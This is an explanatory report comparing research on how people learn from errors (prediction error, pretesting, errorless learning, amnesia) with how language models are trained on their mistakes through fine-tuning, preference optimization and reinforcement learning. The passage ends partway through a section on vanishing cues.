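# Human learning from errors and what it implies for training language models on their mistakes

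## How people and language models learn from an error

Learning from errors is the change in knowledge or behaviour that follows a wrong answer, a failed action or an unmet expectation. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece) also train their systems on mistakes, and they often borrow ideas from psychology. For example, they might reason that a model should be shown the right answer because this works well with pupils, or that penalties may backfire in training because punishment can backfire in children. Some of these inferences are sound and others are not. Judging them requires knowing what changes in a person and in a model after an error is revealed.

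Feedback on an error can carry more or less information. Suppose someone names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A *verdict* indicates only whether the answer is right or wrong, in this case "no". A *correction* gives the right answer, "Canberra". An *explanation* gives the reason, for instance that Sydney and Melbourne competed to be the capital and a new city was the compromise.

### Prediction error in people and animals

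Around the start of the twentieth century, Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal will respond to a neutral cue, such as a tone, once the cue has come before food often enough. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s showed that closeness in time, the assumed cause of this learning, was not enough to produce it. Kamin trained rats on one cue until they fully expected the outcome, then added a second cue alongside the first and kept the outcome the same. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, however many times it came with the outcome. Psychologists call this blocking, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats it as the result that established failed predictions as the main driver of learning.

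Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into arithmetic in 1972. In the slightly simplified form that the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* uses, each cue $d$ has a weight $w_d$, and the learner's prediction $\hat r$ is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. After the outcome $r$ (1 if the food comes, 0 if it doesn't), each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_d = \eta \, x_d \, (r - \hat r)$$

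Here $x_d$ is 1 if the cue was present and 0 if it was absent, and $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error.

A tone that has never predicted anything has a weight of 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first time food follows the tone, the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and the weight rises to 0.2. On the next pairing, the animal partly expects the food, so the error is 0.8 and the weight rises by 0.16 to 0.36. A third pairing raises it to about 0.49. The animal learns less from each successive pairing because the food is less surprising. If the food then fails to arrive, the error is about −0.49 and the weight drops to about 0.39.

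This rule predicts blocking. With the old cue's weight at 1 and the new one's at 0, the prediction is already 1, so the error is 0 and the new cue's weight doesn't change. More surprisingly, the rule also predicts that cues can lose weight while they are still paired with food. Suppose an experimenter trains two cues separately until each has a weight of 1, then presents them together with the usual single helping of food. The animal now predicts 2 and gets 1, so both weights should fall. Animals do respond less to each cue after this treatment, even though they have had more food with those cues than animals that didn't receive it.

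Rescorla and Wagner devised their rule to explain animal learning, but it also describes a fair amount of human learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reviews the cases. In one of the best known, Gluck and Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients who had either a common disease or a rare one. One symptom went with the two diseases equally often, but people who saw it diagnosed the rare disease more often. A simple network that learned by the Rescorla-Wagner rule made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the rule than a shared correct answer would be, because far fewer rules would produce the same mistake.

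The firing of dopamine neurons is a plausible signal for the error in the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa recount that in the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague described dopamine neurons in macaques that fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved this way. Steinberg and colleagues later stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats did learn about the added cue. The formula treats "better than expected" and "worse than expected" alike, but *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the signal for "worse than expected" has a narrower range.

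The rule has well-known holes. An animal that hears a tone many times with no consequence is slower to learn about it afterwards. No reward came and the animal predicted none, so the error was 0 and the rule has nothing to work with, but the animal learned something all the same. People and animals can also revise what they believe about a cue that isn't there, which the rule forbids outright. One repair, which *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* works through, has the learner keep track of its own uncertainty, so that the learning rate shrinks as evidence piles up. The two versions pull apart on a confident error. The plain rule predicts a large change, because the surprise is large; the version with uncertainty predicts a smaller one, because a sure learner is harder to move. (People, after seeing the right answer, correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones,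 which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect.)

### Probabilities in a language model, and how training moves them

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in the text so far and computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a function named *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

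where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 therefore has a probability of 0.45. Below, a model's *confidence* means this probability unless the text says otherwise.

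A language model can answer the same question correctly in one sample and incorrectly in the next, so an error is usually a matter of how often the model gets the question wrong.

Suppose the question about Australia has only three possible answers, each a single token, and the model's logits are 2 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.09, so the model will answer Sydney about two times in three.

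*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training that raises the probability of target answers that someone has supplied. It minimises the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and it does so by gradient descent, that is, by nudging each adjustable number in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single token the direction is simple. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the gradient for each logit as the model's probability minus the target's, where the target is 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. Descending the gradient flips the sign:

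$$\Delta z_k \propto \begin{cases} 1 - p_k & \text{if } k \text{ is the target} \\ -p_k & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

In the example, a step of size 1 raises Canberra's logit by 0.755 and lowers Sydney's by 0.665 and Melbourne's by 0.09. Applying softmax to the new logits gives Canberra a probability of 0.55, Sydney 0.36 and Melbourne 0.09. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers from which the model computes every logit for every prompt. A correction about Australia can therefore shift answers to other questions as well.

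The likeness to Rescorla and Wagner is mathematical. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same softmax gradient as the difference between the probability the model assigned and "what actually happened", which is a prediction error with its sign reversed. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent on the squared error $(r - \hat r)^2$, and Siegel and Allan note that it is mathematically equivalent to the "delta rule" for networks with one layer of inputs and one of outputs. A language model has many layers between the two, so the equivalence holds only at the output. Still, at the point where the error enters, both learners change in proportion to how wrong the prediction was, which is the best reason to expect any human finding to hold for models.

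The supervised update doesn't record that the model made a mistake. The probability of "Sydney" falls the most because it was the highest, and it would fall by the same amount if the model had never produced the word. The update also lowers the probability of every other alternative to the target, including good ones. Xie and colleagues object to standard fine-tuning for this reason, because a question can often be answered with several valid phrasings or lines of reasoning and the training data shows only one.

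### Four ways for a mistake to reach a model

The simplest way to train a language model on a mistake is to fine-tune it on the corrected answer. If a developer notices that the model named Sydney as the capital of Australia, they replace Sydney with Canberra and train the model on the result. The mistake is the reason for creating the training example, but the example doesn't include it.

A developer can instead train on both answers, marking one as preferred and the other as rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites several analyses that split the DPO update into a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer and a negative signal on the rejected one. Because the gap can widen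 even when both probabilities fall, several later variants add a term to ensure that the preferred answer becomes more likely.

A model can also learn from a mistake through reinforcement learning, in which its answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method comes partly from psychology. After watching cats escape from puzzle boxes, Edward Thorndike proposed that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop those with unpleasant ones. In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto extended the Rescorla-Wagner rule into a learning algorithm for machines. In people and animals, *punishment* means a consequence that makes the behaviour before it less frequent. For models, this report uses *penalty* to mean an update that lowers the probability of an output marked as bad. The section on punishment and penalties explains how that probability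 is redistributed.

For mathematics and programming the score can come from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer or running tests, and the method is then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Its most common form is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it for the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one of which, R1-Zero, had no supervised fine-tuning at all. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an *advantage*:

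$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Say the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On an easier problem with six right and two wrong, the figures are 0.58 and −1.73. A wrong answer to a problem that the model usually solves draws a push three times as strong as a wrong answer to one that it usually fails. The numerator is again an outcome minus an expectation, with the group's average standing in for $\hat r$. (Proximal policy optimization, the older method that GRPO simplifies, comes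 closer still, because it trains a separate predictor of reward to supply the expectation.)

When all eight attempts at a problem get the same mark, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1 per cent for a problem the model solves half the time, and about 66 per cent for one it solves one time in twenty. Over the 215,608 problems of a large mathematics dataset, 44 per cent of groups of eight would have identical marks. When every attempt is right, this resembles blocking, in which nothing is learned because the outcome is no surprise. The groups in which every attempt is wrong are more troubling,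 because these are the problems on which a human teacher would most want to step in. A correction would give the training rule a target, which a mark alone does not provide when every attempt fails.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so very hard and very easy problems get less relative weight than in GRPO. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more problems to replace them.

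A score also doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which every token of an answer receives the same reward. If a solution fails because of one wrong step in twenty, the penalty applies to all twenty. The Rescorla-Wagner rule works in much the same way, spreading an error across all the cues that were present.

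The last route is text in the prompt. When a user writes "No, it's Canberra", the model's next answer improves because the probability of an answer depends on the preceding text as well as the weights. The weights don't change, so the old probabilities return when the user opens a new conversation. Corrected targets, preference pairs and scored attempts all alter the weights, so their effects outlast the conversation. An explanation of an error can be part of a target or text in the prompt, but a score alone can't include one.

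These routes differ in whose output they train on, which matters as much as the kind of feedback. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the usual distinction: supervised fine-tuning trains on answers that experts supplied, and reinforcement learning on what the model itself generated. A model's *own errors* are mistakes sampled from the model being trained, which the technical literature calls on-policy. Zhao and colleagues argue that supplied answers can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce by itself, but may not correct errors that arise only when the model continues from its own earlier words. Preference pairs may or may not be on-policy, depending on who wrote the two answers.

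### Pass@k

A model's answers to the same problem vary between samples, so a single accuracy figure leaves out a lot. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators draw a larger number $n$, count the right ones $c$, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a right one:

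$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They average this over the problems. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also warns against putting the measured accuracy into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead, because the result is too low on average. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with 50 right answers among 200 samples, Pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives about 0.95 for Pass@10 (the guide prints 0.94).

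Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on a standard set of competition problems before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Before training, it solved 63.2 per cent of the problems on one try and 96.9 per cent within 256 tries. After training, it solved 76.3 per cent on one try and 95.5 per cent within 256. So the model could already produce a right answer to most of the problems it initially failed, and training made that answer come up sooner without widening the range of problems it could solve. The 256-try figures call for some caution, because a lucky guess at a short numerical answer counts as a success.

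### Testing whether a human finding carries over

A human finding *carries over* if it also holds for language models. For each candidate finding, the following sections cover what mechanism produces it in people, whether language models have that mechanism or something that does the same job, and whether anyone has tested the finding on models directly.

Blocking occurs when one clue already predicts the outcome, so there is no prediction error left to drive learning about a second clue. Supervised fine-tuning has a close equivalent. The push on the target is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the target, and it vanishes as p approaches 1. A model that already gets an answer right from one clue therefore has little pressure to learn from another. This makes blocking a reasonable prediction for language models, but they learn through many layers and from thousands of examples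 at once, so only an experiment on such a model can show whether the effect still occurs.

When the answers conflict, the direct test should take precedence. If a model shows a human pattern through a different mechanism, a developer can rely on the pattern but has no reason to trust the human evidence about when it breaks down. If the mechanism is shared but no one has tested the model for the pattern, the human finding is a hypothesis worth testing.

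Most of the difficulty comes from abilities that people use when learning from an error and that the update rules above do not include. One is memory for particular episodes. Someone who answers "Sydney" and is told the answer is "Canberra" may remember the exchange, including the mistake, and use that memory next time. A weight update makes "Canberra" more probable but does not store a record of the exchange. The nearest equivalent for a language model is having the conversation in its prompt, which helps only while the conversation remains there.

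People can also redirect their attention, and they look more closely at feedback when they are surprised. Psychologists first explained blocking as a failure to attend to the added cue. Siegel and Allan report that the Rescorla-Wagner rule accounted for some findings on how people learn word pairs, but that explaining others still seemed to require attention. Language models have a component called attention, but it sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. How much the model learns from an example depends on the loss and on the settings the developer chose.

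Errors also affect people's motivation and emotions. A pupil can give up, sulk, or work harder to avoid another red mark, and feelings can interfere with quite simple learning. In an experiment by Lanzetta and Orr, which Siegel and Allan describe, people saw a photograph of a face while they heard a tone that came before an electric shock. They learned little about the tone when the face looked fearful. In model training, a reward of −1 is a number that multiplies the update. The calculation has no term for discouragement, so any harm from a penalty must have another cause.

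## Whether to let the learner make errors

A teacher can plan a lesson so that pupils almost never make mistakes, or can let them try first and correct them afterwards. Psychologists call the first approach *errorless learning* and the second *errorful learning*. The developer of a language model similarly chooses between training only on correct solutions and training on text that contains mistakes.

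### The case for avoiding errors

In the 1950s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted programmed instruction, in which a pupil works through a subject in steps small enough to get nearly every one right. At each step the pupil gives a short answer and then sees the correct one. Skinner thought that people learn when a reward follows a correct response. On that view, a wrong answer teaches the pupil nothing and may reinforce the mistake.

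Herbert Terrace gave the idea its best-known experimental support in 1963, with pigeons. The birds earned food by pecking a key when it was red and had to leave it alone when it was green. Trainers usually taught a bird to peck at red first and introduced green later at full brightness, so the bird pecked at green many times before it stopped. Terrace introduced green almost at once, but so dimly and briefly that the bird had little inclination to peck it, and then gradually made it brighter and longer. Birds trained this way hardly ever pecked at green. Terrace also saw signs of agitation, such as wing-flapping, in birds that had learned through errors but not in the others.

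Memory research supplied a separate argument against letting learners make errors. When one cue leads to several memories, they compete, and each becomes harder to retrieve. If someone sees "frog" and guesses "toad" when the answer is "pond", "toad" now competes with "pond", and interference theory predicts that it competes more strongly each time they produce it. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) recounts Butler and Peterson's 1965 finding that people could "stamp in" their wrong answers on a test and give them again later.

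Errorless training may have a drawback that appears only when the rules change. In one early experiment, the trainers swapped the cues after training and began rewarding pecks at the one the pigeons had learned to avoid. Most of the errorless pigeons never pecked it in five days. The effect may be weaker than this suggests. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* describes a test with six pigeons, only two of which had learned without errors, and all but one of the six responded to the newly rewarded colour at about the same rate. These experiments are tiny, but it is reasonable to worry that an animal that never tries an option can't discover that it has become a good one.

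### Guessing before seeing the answer

It is hard to tell whether errors hurt learning, because people make them mostly on hard questions, whose answers they would remember less well anyway. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, avoided this problem by making sure that nearly everyone would answer incorrectly.

Two of the six experiments used questions about things that don't exist, such as the peace treaty that ended the Calumet War. The researchers mixed these with real trivia questions so that people would try to answer. Some people guessed before seeing the "answer" (the Harris Treaty), while others read the question and answer together. The guessers later recalled more when both groups saw the answer for the same amount of time, but the groups recalled about the same amount when the readers saw it for more than twice as long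 as the guessers.

The other four experiments used pairs of loosely related words. People saw a word such as "whale" and tried to guess its partner, "mammal". About 97 per cent of the guesses were wrong, and the experimenters threw out the few that were right. People remembered more of the pairs they had guessed at than of the pairs they had studied for longer, which is the opposite of what interference theory predicts. The advantage was still there a day later.

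Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), in *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, tested whether the benefit of errors depends on how related the words are. They gave some people related word pairs and others unrelated ones. Participants studied some pairs for 5 or 10 seconds. For other pairs, they spent 5 seconds producing a wrong guess and then saw the right answer for 5 seconds. Guessing beat 10 seconds of study when the words were related, but gave no benefit when they were not. A guess at the partner of "whale" is likely to be close in meaning to "mammal", whereas a guess at an arbitrary partner is not close to the answer. Participants didn't notice the benefit, even straight after a task in which guessing had clearly helped them, so a learner's opinion of a teaching method is poor evidence about whether to use it.

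When the answer arrives also matters, at least for word pairs. Hays and colleagues gave 70 students 60 pairs, chosen so that only about one person in twenty would guess the partner. For half the pairs, students had 8 seconds to guess and 5 seconds to see the answer. They studied the other half for the same total of 13 seconds, without guessing. Guessing led to better recall than studying when the answer came immediately, but worse recall when it came about nine and a half minutes later. A second experiment compared pairs with delayed answers to pairs that people had seen only once, for 5 seconds, without guessing. Recall was about the same, so the earlier guess had no measurable effect.

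The old worry about interference had some basis, though. On the final test in that second experiment, people gave their own earlier wrong guess much more often than the word most strongly linked to the cue (0.40 versus 0.09). A third experiment reversed the test, so that people saw "pond" and had to recall "frog", and guessing then helped even with the delay. Hays and colleagues infer that a wrong guess primes related ideas but also suppresses the right answer, so whether guessing helps depends on when learners see the answer and how they are tested on it.

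### Pretests before reading

*The Pretesting Effect* (Richland, Kornell and Kao, 2009) used material closer to schoolwork than word pairs, a two-page text about a painter who lost his colour vision after a car accident. One group of undergraduates spent two minutes answering five questions about the text, such as what doctors call total colour blindness caused by brain damage, then eight minutes reading it. Another group read for the full ten minutes. The first group got 95 per cent of the early questions wrong. On the final test, excluding anything a student knew beforehand, they answered 75 per cent of those same questions correctly, against 56 per cent for the students who only read.

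The same students correctly answered 50 per cent of the questions that had not been on their pretest, slightly below the reading group's 56 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. So the pretest helped only with the questions it included.

Trying to answer pretest questions helps people learn, beyond any benefit from knowing what to look for. In later experiments, Richland and colleagues italicised the key sentences or bolded the key words for everybody, and in the last they had the comparison group memorise the questions without answering them. The pretested group still did better each time.

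Later work has mostly confirmed both halves of the result. A preregistered meta-analysis of such studies found a benefit of 0.54 standard deviations on questions that learners had already attempted, and of 0.04 on new questions about the same material. *Der Vortesteffekt* (Kliegl, 2026), a German review, reaches a similar view and describes when the benefit is large. With a passage about Woodrow Wilson, the advantage of pretesting grew from about 13 per cent after a minute to about 33 per cent after a week. Making three guesses worked better than one. With texts, videos and trivia questions, but not with word pairs, pretesting still helped when the answer came several minutes after the guess. The main exception on new questions is multiple-choice pretests, which in a few studies also helped people with material that the pretest had left out.

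Pretests can work at least as well as the better-known practice of testing people after they study. *Pretesting versus posttesting* (Pan and Sana, 2021) compared the two in five experiments with 1,573 participants. Both led to higher final-test scores than no test, and pretests led to higher scores than posttests overall, whether the final test came five minutes or two days later.

Pretesting may help learners recall facts without helping them understand. In *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, Hausman and Rhodes (2018) asked some students factual questions before they read a passage, such as what share of the Earth's surface glaciers cover in an ice age. They asked others conceptual questions, whose answers students would have to work out from several sentences. The factual pretest helped students answer the same factual questions later. The conceptual pretest didn't help with conceptual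 questions, and students were more likely to repeat their errors on it. Students did better on the repeated conceptual questions when the experimenters gave them corrections or told them whether their pretest answers were right, but Hausman and Rhodes think they had probably just memorised the answers. This makes pretesting weaker evidence that "we learn from our mistakes", because most people who say that mean something closer to understanding than to recalling facts.

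### Why a wrong guess helps

The explanation of the pretesting effect that would appeal most to a machine-learning researcher is error correction. A wrong guess followed by the right answer produces an error signal, which weakens the wrong link. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the softmax gradient in a language model work in a similar way. If this explanation is right, a bigger error should teach more. Kliegl reports that Seabrooke and colleagues found the reverse in 2022. Guesses from the right category helped more than guesses from a different one. Kliegl concludes that nobody has yet produced convincing evidence that error correction causes the pretesting effect.

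Two other explanations have more support. One is that searching for an answer calls up related ideas, which later serve as extra cues for the right one. Trying to complete "drawing" may bring to mind an artist and a canvas, both of which lead easily to "pencil". The other is that guessing makes people curious, so they pay more attention to the answer. In a 2025 experiment that Kliegl describes, a distracting task removed the benefit if people did it while the answer was shown, but not if they did it while guessing.

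Metcalfe and Huelser, in *Learning from errors is attributable to episodic recollection rather than semantic mediation*, dispute the idea that learners reach the right answer by way of related words. They argue that the learner remembers the occasion itself, including the mistake, and uses that memory to recall the right answer. The question remains unsettled, but all three remaining explanations involve mental processes around the moment of feedback, and none is simply that a larger error causes a larger change.

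Kliegl concludes from the evidence that teachers should let learners guess when a plausible wrong answer is meaningfully related to the right one, and should prevent errors when it isn't. Given only the letters "Ku", a German speaker may guess *Kunde* (customer) when the answer is *Kunst* (art), and the guess doesn't help either young or old people remember the answer. Many of the older experiments that favoured errorless learning used material like this, often with amnesic patients, whose condition makes them prone to repeat their errors.

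### Errorless practice of movements

Physical skills are a separate case because a missed putt, unlike a wrong answer, isn't an idea that could lead the learner to the right one. Coaches who use errorless methods start with a version of the task that learners can easily do, then make it harder. A beginner at golf might putt from right beside the hole and then move back. The theory is that people who miss a lot form and test conscious rules about their technique, which burdens working memory and makes the movement less automatic.

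Wong, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning*, pooled 31 experiments with 1,509 participants. For success at the task, such as the share of balls caught, errorless practice had an advantage of 0.506 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.308 to 1.319, so the true effect could easily be zero. (The abstract prints 0.0506, but the interval is centred on 0.506.) For accuracy, such as distance from the target, the advantage was 0.854. When they dropped the two studies most at risk of bias, it fell to 0.358 and the remaining results were much more consistent.

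The advantage of preventing errors varied between groups of learners. It was large on both measures (0.804 for success and 0.873 for accuracy) among people with impairments, such as an intellectual disability, autism or an amputation. Children improved in accuracy but not reliably in success. Among young adults, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Wong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, and some subgroups contain only three or four studies. Still, the results fit reasonably well with the other evidence that preventing errors helps most when learners have trouble making use of them.

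### Two years of algebra

All of these experiments are short and have low stakes for the participants. Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test*, tried the approach with pupils preparing for an algebra exam that New York State requires for high school graduation. Over two years, 175 thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds at a New York City school attended most of a 16-session after-school course taught by four experienced teachers.

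Each pupil studied algebra questions by one method and questions on functions by the other, with eight sessions of each. Under explicit instruction, the teacher taught the material in all eight sessions. Under learning from errors, the pupils spent four sessions taking short tests made of old exam questions, with no teaching. After each test, the teacher received a summary of the class's mistakes and spent the next session on them. In the second year, the teachers switched the methods between the two topics.

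Scores rose by 12.72 percentage points on material taught by explicit instruction and by 10.61 on material taught through errors, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). Teachers had spent 360 minutes on explicit instruction and only 180 on learning from errors, so Metcalfe and colleagues also calculated the gain per hour, which was 2.09 points for explicit instruction and 3.48 for learning from errors.

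That result is encouraging, but it is easy to overstate. The pupils sat through eight sessions either way, so they saved no time. The raw gain was slightly smaller with the error method, and the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage. The gain per hour also includes all of the improvement between the two exams, although the pupils were presumably having ordinary maths lessons over the same months, and no group went without tutoring. If those lessons added the same number of points under both methods, and that number was above about 8.5, explicit instruction would have the larger gain per hour from tutoring. Finally, the error method combined several things that might each help: practice at exam questions, better information for the teacher, and the errors themselves.

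All four teachers did about equally well with explicit instruction, but their results differed a lot when they taught from pupils' errors. Teacher 3's pupils learned far more per hour than with explicit instruction, while Teacher 4's learned about the same amount. Yet both teachers had chosen which problems to go over in much the same way, concentrating on those their pupils had got wrong. How closely the lessons matched a pupil's own errors didn't predict that pupil's gain at all.

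Metcalfe and colleagues went through the video recordings second by second to see what the teachers had done differently. Teacher 4 spent most of the time on how to reach the correct answer, and lectured for much of it. Teacher 3 talked with the pupils and spent about half the time on why they had gone wrong. Across all the pupils, more time discussing the reasons for an error was associated with larger gains. Time spent discussing the correct method was unrelated to gains, and more time lecturing, whether on the errors or the correct method, was associated with smaller gains.

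Teachers 2 and 3, who favoured discussion, may simply have been better teachers. Metcalfe and colleagues reply that better teachers should have done better at explicit instruction too, and these two didn't. That is a fair point, but there were only four teachers, and nobody assigned them a style. Metcalfe and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

### Mistakes and repairs in a model's training text

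For a language model, the counterpart of errorless learning is supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions only. A developer collects worked solutions, discards those with a wrong final answer and trains on the rest. The counterpart of errorful learning is less obvious, but one candidate is training on solutions that include a wrong step, an acknowledgement of the error and a corrected step.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make a mistake when the target text includes that mistake. Suppose the target for the question about Australia's capital is "Sydney. No, Canberra." and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.665. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each next token in the target, so by the arithmetic of the previous section, the update pushes the logit of "Sydney" up by 0.335. Skinner would have expected this result from letting a learner make errors.

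A developer can avoid this by masking, which means leaving the mistaken tokens out of the loss. "Sydney" stays in the context, but the update doesn't make the model more likely to write it. The update instead raises the probability of "Canberra" after "Sydney. No,". That probability can be high even when the probability of "Canberra" straight after the question is low.

The ability to repair mistakes is useful when solutions are long. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the answer. The model then succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If it could repair half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If learning to repair mistakes also raised its error rate to 3 per cent per step, it would still succeed about 74 per cent of the time, but at 4 per cent the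 benefit would be gone. Training on repairs therefore helps as long as the model repairs more mistakes than the training adds.

Ye and colleagues tested this in 2024, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated school maths problems, for which a program can check every step. They inserted wrong steps into some of the solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step. Models trained on this text solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Masking the wrong steps was unnecessary, because the models did not become much more prone to error when they wrote their own solutions. But timing mattered, because a model trained first on only error-free solutions did not learn to correct errors from light fine-tuning on repairs.

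These were small models working on artificial problems, and a program had inserted the mistakes. Newer reasoning models suggest that a developer may not need to write any corrections. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning, began to go back over its own steps and revise them during reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the final answer, so a solution that went wrong and recovered earned as much as one that never went wrong. But the basic scheme also reinforces the mistake, because it gives every token of a successful answer equal credit.

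### Recovering from an error and knowing the answer

"Learning from errors" can mean two different things. Training on repairs aims to make a learner better at noticing and correcting mistakes, while the experiments with people show that a learner can know the answer better after first getting it wrong.

In the final test of Kornell, Hays and Bjork's experiments, participants see "whale" again and have to give its partner. They get no credit for saying "dolphin" first and then correcting themselves. Richland and colleagues' questions about colour blindness work the same way. In both studies, making the error raises the chance of a right answer when the question is asked again. The algebra lessons come closest to teaching recovery, since some of the discussion was about how to recognise a mistake and avoid it in future. But we can't tell from the exam scores whether the pupils made fewer mistakes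 or caught more of them.

The pretesting effect, found in human experiments on guessing, therefore doesn't support training a model on mistakes and their corrections. The case for such training rests on experiments with models and on the fact that longer solutions have more chances for error.

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model can't learn an answer better by first getting it wrong, as people can. When it is trained to name Canberra as Australia's capital, the update is the same whether or not it has just answered "Sydney". A person who has just guessed is more curious, has related ideas in mind and may remember the moment later. The model has none of these advantages during the update unless the developer includes the guess in the training text.

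That last option could be tested by training one copy of a model on questions followed by their answers, and another on the same questions followed by its own wrong guess, masked, and then the answer. Both copies would then be tested on the questions alone. If the second did better, something like the human effect would have carried over. There is no strong reason to expect this, because the second copy is trained to give the answer after a wrong guess but tested without one.

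## Why some learners repeat an error they have just seen

A wrong guess can help a healthy learner remember the right answer, but it usually makes learning harder for people with amnesia. They have severe trouble remembering recent events, though their intelligence and language may be normal. They may repeat a wrong answer minutes after someone corrects it. Small language models do something similar when a failed attempt stays in the prompt.

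### Guessing with amnesia

*When implicit learning fails* (Baddeley and Wilson, 1994) compared people with amnesia, healthy older adults and young adults on a word-learning task. In tasks of this kind, the experimenter gives the first letters of a word, such as BL, which have many possible completions. In the errorful condition, the learner guesses words such as BLEAK before hearing that the answer is BLIND. In the errorless condition, the experimenter gives the answer straight away. Baddeley and Wilson then tested learning over nine trials.

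All three groups did better after errorless learning, and the amnesic group benefited most. Page, Wilson and colleagues report in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?* that all 16 members of the amnesic group learned better without errors. The young adults scored close to the maximum either way, which left them little room to improve, so the consistency within the amnesic group is better evidence than the difference between groups.

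Baddeley and Wilson explain the result with two kinds of memory. Explicit memory is conscious recollection, for instance of being told that the word wasn't BLEAK. Implicit memory is the effect of an experience on later behaviour without any recollection of it. Saying a word, right or wrong, makes it come to mind more easily next time, which psychologists call priming. A healthy learner who sees BL again may think of both BLEAK and BLIND, but remembers which one was the mistake. A person with amnesia doesn't remember being corrected, so they give the stronger response, and guessing has strengthened the wrong one. On this account, one of the main functions of explicit memory is to eliminate errors.

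### Vanishing cues

Errorless learning in this form gives the learner little to do. The method of vanishing cues instead has learners produce the answer themselves, with enough help to limit their mistakes. Glisky, Schacter and Tulving adapted it from Skinner's work on teaching machines and used it to teach computer terms to four patients (*Learning and retention of computer-related vocabulary in memory-impaired patients*, 1986).

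The patient saw a definition, such as "programs that the computer carries out", followed by the first letter of the word. Every ten seconds without a correct answer, another letter appeared, until the patient said "software" or the whole word was on the screen. On the next trial, the computer showed one letter fewer than the patient had just needed. For a second list of words, the patient saw each definition for ten seconds, tried to answer, and then saw the word.

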